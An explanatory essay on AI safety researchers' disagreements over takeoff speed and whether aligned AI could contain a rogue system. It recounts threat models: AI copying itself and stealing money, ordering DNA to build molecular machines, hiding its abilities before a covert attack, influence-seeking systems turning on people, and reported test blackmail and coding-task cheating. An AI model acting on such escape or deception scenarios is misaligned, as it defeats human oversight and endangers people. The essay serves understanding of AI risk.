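# How AI safety researchers disagree about the power of advanced AI and about defending against it

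## The three camps and the question that divides them

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm. They disagree about how powerful AI will become, how quickly, and whether AI that does what people want could restrain AI that does not.

The last disagreement is about whether many well-behaved AI systems could defeat a rogue one. Suppose that many capable AI systems are writing software, running laboratories and guarding computer networks, and that all of them do what the people in charge of them intend. Then one system appears that does not. It copies itself onto rented computers, earns or steals money, and works against the people who try to shut it down. Some researchers think the well-behaved systems would win because they have far more computing power behind them. Others expect a long struggle that humanity might lose. Still others find the scenario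 unrealistic because they expect the first system that pulls well ahead to decide the outcome before it has any serious rivals.

All of these answers use a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Superintelligence (ASI) means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of that work. An aligned system reliably does what its legitimate developers and users intend, and a misaligned system does not. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

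The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to stop an attacker who spends a given amount. If it takes ten dollars of defence to stop one dollar of attack, aligned systems need at least ten times the attacker's resources to stop it. So counting the systems on each side isn't enough to predict who would win in the scenario above.

### What "slow" takeoff means

Much of the argument about speed goes back to a definition that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in his February 2018 blog post "Takeoff Speeds". Until then, the economist Robin Hanson had been the best-known defender of gradual change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts how Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments, added new ones and took over that role.

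In a definition that Kokotajlo quotes in a note for the research group AI Impacts, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The same should hold at other scales, so that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

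Whether a takeoff counts as slow depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. A reply to the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through the simplest case, in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and world output is the sum of human and AI output. The reply is presumably by Christiano, since its writer refers to the definition of a slow takeoff as his own.

If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, raising the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from 1/81 to 1, raising the total from about 1.01 to 2. That is slightly less than a doubling, and a little growth in human output would make up the difference. Tripling every year is therefore roughly the boundary between slow and fast.

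If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of the world economy begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, the economy has grown by about 12%. By Christiano's definition, this takeoff is fast, even though AI output grew smoothly throughout. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses graphs to argue similarly that AI can improve steadily for years while its share of the economy is too small to notice, and that by the time it shows up in GDP, it is close to transforming everything.

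Real economies are more complicated than this. Where AI and people need each other's work, their combined output exceeds the sum of their separate outputs, and the growth spreads over more years. Christiano, who presumably wrote the reply, had given fast takeoff a 30% chance in the original post and raised that to 40–50% in the reply. But nearly all of that probability was for scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. He gave less than 10% to scenarios in which AI leaps ahead abruptly. A researcher can thus think a "fast" takeoff is about as likely as not and still consider an abrupt leap unlikely.

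Researchers also use the word "slow" differently. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, used it for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. He called a takeoff of months or years "moderate" and one of minutes to days "fast". Christiano would therefore call a transition over four or five years slow, Bostrom would call it moderate, and most people outside the field would call it alarmingly quick.

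Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complains in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that people hear "slow" and assume there is plenty of time, when Christiano's side mostly means that progress will be smooth. Raemon weakly expects a smooth takeoff to finish sooner by the calendar than a sharp one, because in a smooth takeoff developers use each generation of AI to help build the next, whereas in a sharp one AI makes no serious contribution to AI research until near the end. He suggests using "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead, and worries that policymakers who hear the older terms will plan for the wrong situation.

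Even a smooth takeoff could be quick. The researcher Tom Davidson expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one next to it.

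"Gradual" is a better word than "slow" for what Christiano had in mind. He cared most about what the world looks like just before the strongest systems arrive. In a gradual takeoff, slightly weaker systems are already everywhere and have changed the world a great deal. In a fast one, the world looks fairly ordinary except that somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate everyone else. This matters for defence because in a gradual takeoff the defenders have strong AI too.

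### A map of the camps

In January 2025, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, published *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, whose last point is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. One reader objected in a comment on the LessWrong copy and sorted about a dozen people, organisations and essays into three camps. The comment is informal but a useful starting point, because it sorts people by the kind of threat they imagine as well as by how worried they are.

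The commenter counted Barak and Eric Drexler among the optimists. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, pictures people using many separate AI services to do the work of the "good" AGI. The commenter placed Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned, among those who worry about a gradual takeoff, along with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who work there. The same camp includes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

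The fast-takeoff camp includes Bostrom and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. The camp's main expectation, which MIRI states in *The Problem*, is that superintelligence will probably follow quickly once AI has human-level generality. This would happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research to build better AI, which is then better at that research.

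| Camp | Whom the commenter placed there | The threat they picture | What they expect of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | Drexler; Barak; a proposal titled "A Solution for AGI/ASI Safety" | Mainly people who put AI to bad use | Aligned AI keeps misaligned AI in check |
| Gradual takeoff | Redwood Research, Shlegeris and Greenblatt; Hendrycks; Anthropic; Drexler again | AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, which builds mirror bacteria and threatens humanity into obedience; or AI that people come to depend on and that slowly becomes misaligned | A drawn-out war with an uncertain result, perhaps with negotiations; aligned AI may exist and still lose |
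| Fast takeoff | MIRI; Bostrom; an essay titled "The Case Against AI Control Research" | AI that improves itself to superintelligence, escapes, and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves | No defence works after the escape; everything depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned |

Mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Researchers in the fast-takeoff camp worry about a million AI systems doing AI research, each at the level of von Neumann, who represents the upper end of human ability here. They do not think AI at that level is very dangerous in itself. They also worry much less about the second superintelligence than about the first, because they expect the first to have already destroyed the world or made it permanently safe by the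 time the second arrives.

Several placements are shaky. Drexler appears in two camps because the commenter had two of his essays in mind. One is about AI as services, and the other is about using superintelligent systems without letting them collude against the people who rely on them to check each other. One person can easily hold both views, so in his case the commenter was sorting essays. The commenter marked Anthropic's placement as a guess with an "I think". Hendrycks fits his camp's label but not its main story, because by the commenter's own account he expects no war. In his scenario, AI starts out aligned, the economy comes to depend on it, and people fall for its propaganda while it evolves away from what they wanted. The commenter stood between the gradual and fast camps.

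Barak is an optimist who expects powerful AI soon and does not think safety will take care of itself. He wrote that AI would reach "AGI level" in its technical capabilities within two to four years (between January 2027 and January 2029) and would become superhuman in a growing number of respects over about the same period. He expected the economic and social effects to take significantly longer. He also expected no single AGI moment, and suggested that people might recognise AGI only in retrospect, the way officials declare recessions.

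The first of Barak's six points is that AI safety will not be solved on its own. A year later, in *State of AI safety* (2026), he wrote that capabilities were still improving exponentially and society was still not ready. He is optimistic about containment because he thinks the harm a misaligned system can do depends on its power relative to the aligned systems around it.

### Speed, number and defence

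The map combines three separate questions: how fast the takeoff is, how many systems or developers are at the front when it happens, and how hard it is to defend against a hostile one. Even if each question had only two possible answers, there would be eight combinations, and the map includes only three. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that collects the field's recurring disputes, usefully keeps many of these questions apart.

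Speed can be measured in several ways. Christiano measured it by world output. The wiki page also lists the time AI takes to go from clearly worse than people at some important task to vastly better at it. That time could be short for AI research and long for, say, building nanotechnology. The page also distinguishes clock time from subjective time, since an AI that thinks much faster than a person can get a great deal done in a week.

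The number of leading systems depends only partly on takeoff speed. A very fast takeoff makes it easier for one project to leave the rest behind. But if five companies are within weeks of each other and learn from each other's results, even a fast takeoff could leave five systems at the top. *List of disagreements in AI safety* also includes a decisive strategic advantage without any discontinuity. Progress could be smooth for everyone while one developer's small lead compounds until nobody can catch up. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about such issues, including how much AI projects would share knowledge and how much an AI's resources would be its own rather than spread across the world.

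Barak's confidence depends more on his answer to this question than on speed. He wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity, "we'd be doomed". MIRI would agree, but the two sides disagree about whether such a world is likely.

Counting the separate actors among AI systems is also harder than it looks. The commenter's main objection to the optimists was that AI systems are far more alike than people are. The strongest system can copy itself until it occupies most of the world's computers, and a mistake that misaligns one system may misalign the others for the same reason. A thousand copies of one model may therefore count as a single actor. Another participant answered that this is more true of systems within one company than of systems from different companies, which would probably have different values.

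The remaining question is how easy defence would be, which a fast takeoff does not determine. Someone replied to the commenter that even if AI went from von Neumann's level to superintelligence in six months, six months might be long enough to win a war. The commenter accepted this and agreed that there was no reason to think only fast takeoffs were both likely and dangerous.

A gradual takeoff does not guarantee an easy defence either. A reader of "Takeoff Speeds" argued that it could be worse in at least one way. In a fast takeoff, an aligned AI that arrives first has only human opponents and needs just enough power to stop anyone from building a misaligned rival. In a gradual takeoff, an aligned AI may have to compete with misaligned systems already running, and stay safe while doing so. Christiano replied that neither case was strictly easier.

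*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws the camps differently. It sorts experts by how they regard the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and calls them doomers, worriers and dismissers. Doomers often put the chance of catastrophe above 95%. Worriers' estimates range from below 0.1% to above 90%, and by the post's guess this camp includes most people in AGI safety and policy. Dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy. Barak says that a misaligned superintelligence could cause massive harm, so he would be a worrier under this scheme, as would most of the people who disagree with him about defence.

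Views on takeoff speed don't determine which group someone belongs to either. The post at first attributed the doomers' view to a belief that AI will suddenly acquire some "secret sauce" of intelligence. A commenter objected that Connor Leahy, one of the post's two named doomers, is frightened because he thinks no secret sauce is left to find and more data and computing power will be enough. One reason the post gives for being a dismisser is the belief that change will be gradual enough for society to adjust. On the LessWrong map, Redwood Research also expects gradual change but is preparing for a fight.

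## The argument for a fast takeoff

The case for a fast takeoff begins with the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

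Good was hopeful about this. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people will ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the researchers who took up his argument doubt that it will be that docile.

Good's argument needs several more premises to imply that one system would take over the world within months. The system's ability to find improvements has to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. One project has to pull ahead before its rivals copy what it has learned. The system then has to turn its advantage in thinking into physical power before anyone can stop it. Whether this ends in disaster depends on the system's goals.

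### How much improvement pays for itself

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats self-improvement as an investment, where the return is how much better an AI gets at thinking for the effort it puts into improving itself. He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies away when k is below one and grows when it is above one. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 for the undelayed neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

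For AI, the corresponding quantities are the return on each round of improvement and the time a round takes. An intelligence explosion requires large returns and short rounds. If returns diminish steeply, a million artificial von Neumanns would achieve only a little more than one, and might not be worth their cost. If returns resemble those of the world economy, AI would speed up growth gradually, and no single system would contribute more than a small fraction of the progress.

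Yudkowsky expects an intelligence explosion, largely because of how human intelligence evolved. Natural selection is blind and wasteful, yet it did not need ten times as long for each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains. This suggests that building better minds does not get steeply harder, at least up to the human level. People invented farming, science and computers, but could not use those gains to improve their own brains. An AI could add hardware or rewrite its own algorithms, so its intelligence should grow at an accelerating rate rather than at the steady pace of natural selection. Yudkowsky also sees plenty of room above the human level, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

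Yudkowsky expects an AI to favour quick improvements. In a footnote he compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. The second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if the AI keeps reinvesting the returns. An AI would therefore rewrite its code, or rent or steal computers, long before it built a chip factory. He is much less sure how long it would take to reach superintelligence, and allows for anything from seconds to years.

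The evidence from evolution doesn't fully support this conclusion. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the most impressive gains all come from one species, and that a step's difficulty for evolution is almost certainly different from its difficulty for engineers. Fossils also can't show what happens above the human level. He replies that nobody knows of a reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that point. That is fair, but the difficulty could also increase gradually, which might be enough to turn an explosion into ordinary growth.

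### When the system does its own research

Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as a simple equation in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is how much skilled effort goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain requires.

Suppose a research team of fixed size makes all the improvements to an AI system. If recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves at a steady rate, and if recalcitrance rises, progress slows down. Now suppose the system improves itself, and its optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence. With constant recalcitrance, a system that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so its intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence does, the two effects cancel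 and progress is steady again. If recalcitrance falls, each doubling takes less time than the last.

Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than outsiders do. Until then, progress depends mostly on how many people and how much money the developers can add, but afterwards every gain adds to the effort behind the next one. This doesn't by itself make the takeoff fast, because regular doubling is exponential growth, which can be slow. Yudkowsky gives the example of productivity in rich countries, which on one estimate grew exponentially at about 0.75% a year for much of the twentieth century.

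Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff therefore requires low recalcitrance, a very large increase in optimisation power, or both. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter on speed, found the argument weak. Bostrom's main reasons for expecting low recalcitrance included "overhangs", stocks of spare computing power or digitised knowledge that a new system could exploit at once. The participant thought that developers had probably used these up already, and that they would give only a one-off boost anyway. Cheaper hardware helps every software project, so it gives no special reason to expect AI to take off. The argument then depends mostly on rising optimisation power, and so on the feedback that Good described.

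### One project or many

In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether AI could improve itself very quickly. James Miller and Carl Shulman wrote guest posts, and Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person in 2011. Much of the disagreement was about whether an intelligence explosion would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

Robin Hanson's objection is that innovation comes from many actors, each of whom contributes a little. Any one AI project would get most of its improvements from outside, just as a company today relies on tools and discoveries that others produced. As Yudkowsky describes the view, successful AI designs would become similar enough for projects to trade improvements. A project would usually earn more by selling an innovation to everyone than by keeping it, much as Stephen King earns more by selling a novel than by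 being its only reader. Projects that fell behind could catch up cheaply, as China did by importing knowledge that others had already paid for. Hanson still expected enormous change, with the world economy doubling every month to every year. He just didn't expect any one part of it to take off alone. (Yudkowsky noted that Hanson had not confirmed his rough summary of the view.)

Yudkowsky replied that whether one AI project pulls far ahead depends on how much its rivals can copy. Countries share knowledge, which keeps the leading economy from pulling far ahead of the rest. Our ancestors pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because the genes for better brains could not pass from one species to the other. He thought AI projects might be more like separate species. In 2013 their designs differed so much that one project could make little use of another's improvements, and the leaders had reasons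 to keep secrets. If the leader were seven days ahead when its abilities suddenly jumped, that might be enough time for it to shut its competitors down. It would also have no reason to sell a discovery that it could use to take over.

Yudkowsky conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, and that Hanson had moved him "significantly" towards taking the many-project scenario seriously. He still thought a single winner was more likely, because large enough returns would produce one whatever else was true. Events since then give some support to both views. Most leading developers have settled on one broad design, the large language model, as Hanson's view would suggest. But they also publish much less about how they build their systems, which makes copying harder and so favors Yudkowsky's view.

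They disagreed about method too. Hanson compared AI with earlier accelerations in growth, such as the arrival of farming. Yudkowsky complained that everyone picks a different comparison. The inventor Ray Kurzweil chose the steady improvement of computer chips, and an online critic chose past beliefs in a coming new world, none of which had come true. Yudkowsky preferred to look for underlying causes, and objected that Hanson's models left out minds smarter than any human. Hanson answered that all models leave out important factors, and that he did not think the effects of such minds were negligible.

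Even if Hanson is right about the number of projects, people may not be safe. Yudkowsky points out that AI systems could trade improvements that human brains can't use. People would then be like the citizens of a poor country cut off from foreign investment while the economy around them grew very quickly.

### From a lead to control of the world

Researchers who expect a fast takeoff spend little time on defence because they expect the first superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, compared the gap between a superintelligence and people to that between people and ants. He said that whoever had such a system could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now, and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else.

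With that advantage, the first superintelligence could take control of the computers and factories that a rival would need, so this camp worries little about a second one. Yudkowsky says that a fast takeoff could turn out well or badly, depending on the first system's goals.

Proponents of a fast takeoff also have to explain how a computer program could gain control of anything physical. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, the AI first buys or steals computing power and improves itself until it can predict how proteins fold. It then emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which advertised 72-hour turnaround. It uses the proteins they make to build improved versions of ribosomes, the molecular machines that assemble proteins in living cells. These build further molecular machines, and soon the AI can manufacture things without human suppliers.

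In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also describes an AI that hides its abilities while people could still switch it off, and prepares in secret. It might spread self-replicating devices around the world in amounts too small to detect. At a set time, the devices would multiply and attack everywhere at once, ending the conflict with the AI's first open move.

The early steps are ordinary, since people rent and steal computing power every day and laboratories make DNA and proteins to order. Protein folding was a hard unsolved problem in 2013, but since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of most single proteins well. AlphaFold is a narrow program, so solving this problem did not require superintelligence. It also did not lead quickly to nanotechnology, as nobody has used AlphaFold to build a molecular factory.

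The later steps are conjecture. Molecular machines can copy themselves, as living cells do, but Yudkowsky himself noted that engineers had not yet built a fully self-replicating system. Nobody knows whether an AI could design one that works outside a cell, or how many slow experiments it would need. For a secret worldwide attack, the devices would also have to spread unnoticed and then work as planned without a full-scale test.

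Yudkowsky answers that the scenario is only an example and that a superintelligence might find a smarter and faster route. He is right that refuting one route doesn't rule out the others. But the argument then depends on a general belief that enough intelligence will find some quick way to gain physical power, which is much harder to check than a claim about proteins.

### A new paradigm that needs little computing power

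Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, argues for a fast takeoff on different grounds. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where "foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff, he says that large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects somebody to discover a new kind of AI that learns more like the human brain does.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as a fairly uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units, and as the source of most human intelligence. The instructions for building a brain fit in a rather small genome, so he infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The same brain design, unmodified, produced farming, computers and rockets. An AI built on such a core would not need a separate research project for every new job. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled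 robot within hours, and Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to learn the same way.

He guesses that training such a system to human level would take a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4, a language model from that time, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so his guess comes to about 2 × 10²². One gaming graphics card might be enough, though he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips. He thinks superintelligence might take 0 to 30 more person-years of research once the new approach does anything impressive. By his account, the same step takes millions of person-years in the scenario forecast *AI 2027*. He expects the step to last two years at most, and it could take no extra time if a single training run covered it. He thinks the new approach itself is "probably" 5 to 25 years away.

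In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects low recalcitrance. He thinks takeoff would be fast even if optimisation power never rose, so it doesn't require recursive self-improvement. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point. Byrnes thinks that by the time an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, and further self-improvement will only shorten a transition that is almost over.

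This leaves little room for defence. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train a superintelligence, so monitoring the largest data centres would help only slightly. Paul Christiano has suggested that aligned AI could use up the world's "free energy", meaning the unguarded computers, untaken profits and other opportunities that a misaligned AI might exploit. Byrnes replies that a much smarter system will find opportunities that earlier systems missed. Even if AI reached superintelligence in three or five steps, he expects at least one step to be large enough for the new system to overwhelm everything before it. An aligned AI that secured every data centre in the world would itself have had a decisive strategic advantage.

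The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful approach if it existed. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in potentially lucrative technologies. But he lists a few ideas that could have come years earlier, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and (arguably) nuclear chain reactions. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has resisted proof despite a million-dollar prize, yet its proof might be elegant. Researchers were also confused about cause and effect in statistics for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework. Byrnes's best answer is again the cortex, because it already does things that researchers cannot yet reproduce using their theories of how it works.

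The cortex is good evidence that a more efficient learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that people will get hardly any use out of a half-understood version. Byrnes's timetable depends on the second claim. A commenter on the post expects developers to build a weaker, less efficient version first, run it on a huge cluster and perhaps combine it with language models. The commenter expects such a system to be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The commenter adds that the core of a modern language model could be explained in about 30 pages, yet took years of research to develop.

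Byrnes compares his new kind of AI with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games. He argues that reaching the level of a skilled human was hard, but going far beyond it took little extra work. The commenter estimates that in Go, going far beyond that level took 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching it, and points out that Go and chess programs took years to pass through the range of human ability.

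Byrnes argues that if the new AI were already impressive, some missing ingredient would have to keep it short of superintelligence despite hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. The commenter suggests efficiency, since it could take a long time to get from an algorithm that needs a thousand times the brain's computing power to one that needs no more than the brain. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes replied that language models' long run of efficiency gains comes largely from their dependence on data and computing power, and would not carry over to the new AI. Nobody can check this until the new approach exists. His claim that language models will fall short is easier to test, and he wrote that the answer should come "quite soon".

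### Whether there is only one chance

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, presented the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current training methods give AIs preferences that nobody can predict and that almost certainly conflict with ours. They compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, but their love of ice cream would have been hard to predict from this.

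The central difficulty the book describes is a gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work on the first attempt after it.

This argument does not require a fast takeoff. In an appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that AI may improve slowly, and answer with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves. However slowly the dragons grow, the adults will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". The story assumes, without giving a reason, that the dragons side with one another against people. Anyone who hopes that aligned AI will restrain misaligned AI would dispute that assumption.

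Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there is such a sharp gap. They have a stake in the argument because they run Mechanize, a company whose work critics say will destroy the world. They point out that there is a large range between powerless and all-powerful, which includes companies like Microsoft that would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through the same range, with failures along the way that people can observe and correct. Developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, finding problems and fixing them.

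They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, so it resembles learning more than evolution. On this view, developers mostly get what they train for, much as a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

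Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence that an AI is friendly, because developers trained it to seem so, and treat bad behaviour as a sign of alien drives. Their examples of bad behaviour include blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and antisemitic rants. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of these are recognisably human. They compare the book's reasoning to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in it without specific evidence.

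One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that some dangers may not appear until AI is very capable, so the case for them has to rest on logical argument instead of experiment. The reader added that when researchers do produce the dangerous behaviour in weaker systems, critics dismiss the tests as artificial. Another reader called the dispute about alien preferences a distraction, since a single human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous.

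The second reader's point makes the observation that AI misbehaves in human ways much less persuasive. The reply about evidence is only partly convincing. A weak AI might behave well because it has good goals or because misbehaving would gain it nothing, and the difference would matter enormously later on. But if both explanations predict the same behaviour today, that behaviour justifies neither the book's near-certainty of disaster nor complacency.

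The argument from iteration also depends on how long AI takes to become powerful. Microsoft took decades to reach its present size, which gave governments, courts and competitors time to respond. Developers could learn from many failures if AI took years to gain comparable power, but they might not finish investigating the first failure if it took the few weeks that some in the fast-takeoff camp expect.

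## The argument for a gradual takeoff that can still end in disaster

Christiano expects developers to have years rather than weeks to learn from their failures. He argues in "Takeoff Speeds" that because a worse version of a technology is easier to build, somebody will probably build a slightly less capable AI before anyone builds an extremely capable one. He also claims that the slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power. If he is right on both counts, takeoff will be gradual, and the strongest system will have rivals that are nearly as capable.

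Profit gives people a reason to build weaker AI first. Christiano argues that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth spending half as much on one that could merely transform the world. The owner would have earned enormous profits in the meantime. He also expects recursive self-improvement to speed up progress gradually, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before AI that is great at it. He thinks most past technologies fit this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

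Yudkowsky went through the post line by line in 2021. He accepted that some weaker version always comes first, but denied that the weaker version has to matter. Fermi's reactor was almost the same machine an hour before it became self-sustaining, yet it produced hardly any power. He also couldn't name a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's value. He added that regulation would hold back an AI that was merely useful. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and then wait for bureaucracies, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He forecast that the world economy would keep growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

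Hundreds of millions of people have since started using language models, which fits Christiano's picture of weaker systems spreading first. But Yudkowsky had allowed for this, saying that developers might well make money from early systems, such as a superhuman translator, and that everyone would still die afterwards. He doubted that such systems would double the world economy in four years, and so far they haven't.

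### The comparison with chimpanzees

Christiano thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the difference between people and chimpanzees. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and seems to work in much the same way, but only people build rockets. If AI develops similarly, a modest increase in scale could turn a nearly useless system into one that outclasses everything else.

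He replies that natural selection hardly favored skill at inventing technology, doing science or building up a culture in chimpanzees, because their success depends very little on these skills. It would not be surprising if a few simple changes made them much better at all three. Natural selection also doesn't favor traits because they will matter many generations later. And it acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing on knowledge to the next generation, even though a group that does so can outcompete every other species. When circumstances change and a neglected skill becomes useful, evolution can start selecting for it very quickly.

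AI developers, on the other hand, are always trying to make their systems useful. The AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would be built to do valuable work, so it would look nothing like a real chimpanzee. Christiano thought such an AI would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in the world of 2018. He expects usefulness to improve more smoothly, with sudden jumps mostly in qualities that nobody is trying to improve.

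Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, splits this reply into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. One is that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which he considered roughly 50% likely. One reason for doubt is that culture may suddenly become more useful once a species copies skills accurately enough. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about ten learners on average, and at 95% it lasts for about twenty, so a small gain in accuracy has a large effect, whatever evolution was selecting for.

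Ngo gave only a 30% chance to the other claim, that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. For example, researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. Such an oversight could matter more when computing power is growing quickly, because an idea that would bring a modest jump on today's computers might bring a much larger one if it were first used ten years later. Developers also can't always specify the abilities they want. If they train AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that broader intelligence follows, they could miss such improvements for much the same reasons that evolution did. Ngo still found Christiano's argument plausible, and writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

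Yudkowsky answers that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection added a fairly small number of genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee and produced a mind that could master nuclear physics. So for some designs, a small change makes a mind far more general, and AI developers might come across one too. In his reply, Christiano explains why the human case is weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI, but he doesn't give evidence against one.

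### Losing control without a sudden takeover

A gradual takeoff gives people more time, but Christiano isn't confident that they will use it well. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes two ways people could lose control after AI has spread through the economy. He thinks faster progress would make both worse, but writes that he is scared "even if we have several years".

One route to disaster starts with pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate. It works badly for helping that person decide whether the vote would bring about the kind of society they want. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try so many strategies. Companies that use AI to raise profits may manipulate customers and capture regulators. Police forces that use it to reduce complaints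 may suppress them and hide their own failures.

For a while, people could notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would pursue easily measured goals of its own. Many people would be getting richer in the meantime, and people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

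In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains why the world could become so hard to follow. There would be a great many AI systems, and they would think very quickly and have processed far more data about their fields than any person. Today, people who put AI to work often have to understand the field well, but AI could take over that job too.

The other route involves AI systems that seek influence. Training selects behaviors that score well from a huge number of possibilities. An AI that understood its situation and wanted influence would also score well, because it would see that good scores lead people to rely on it. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. He finds it very plausible that they would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers worked hard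 to prevent it.

Such systems would help people for as long as doing so brought them influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to fail, and those failures would cause others. At some point, the influence-seeking systems would expect to gain more from the chaos than from continuing to cooperate. Since this would be true of many of them at once, they could all turn on people without having agreed on a plan. People would then have no chance to correct the mistake. This might happen without violence. For example, a general might give an order and find that an automated army ignores it.

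Smaller failures would probably happen first, but they might not be enough warning. Christiano points out that if developers are good at catching small failures, there may never be a medium-sized one that persuades governments to pay for a solution.

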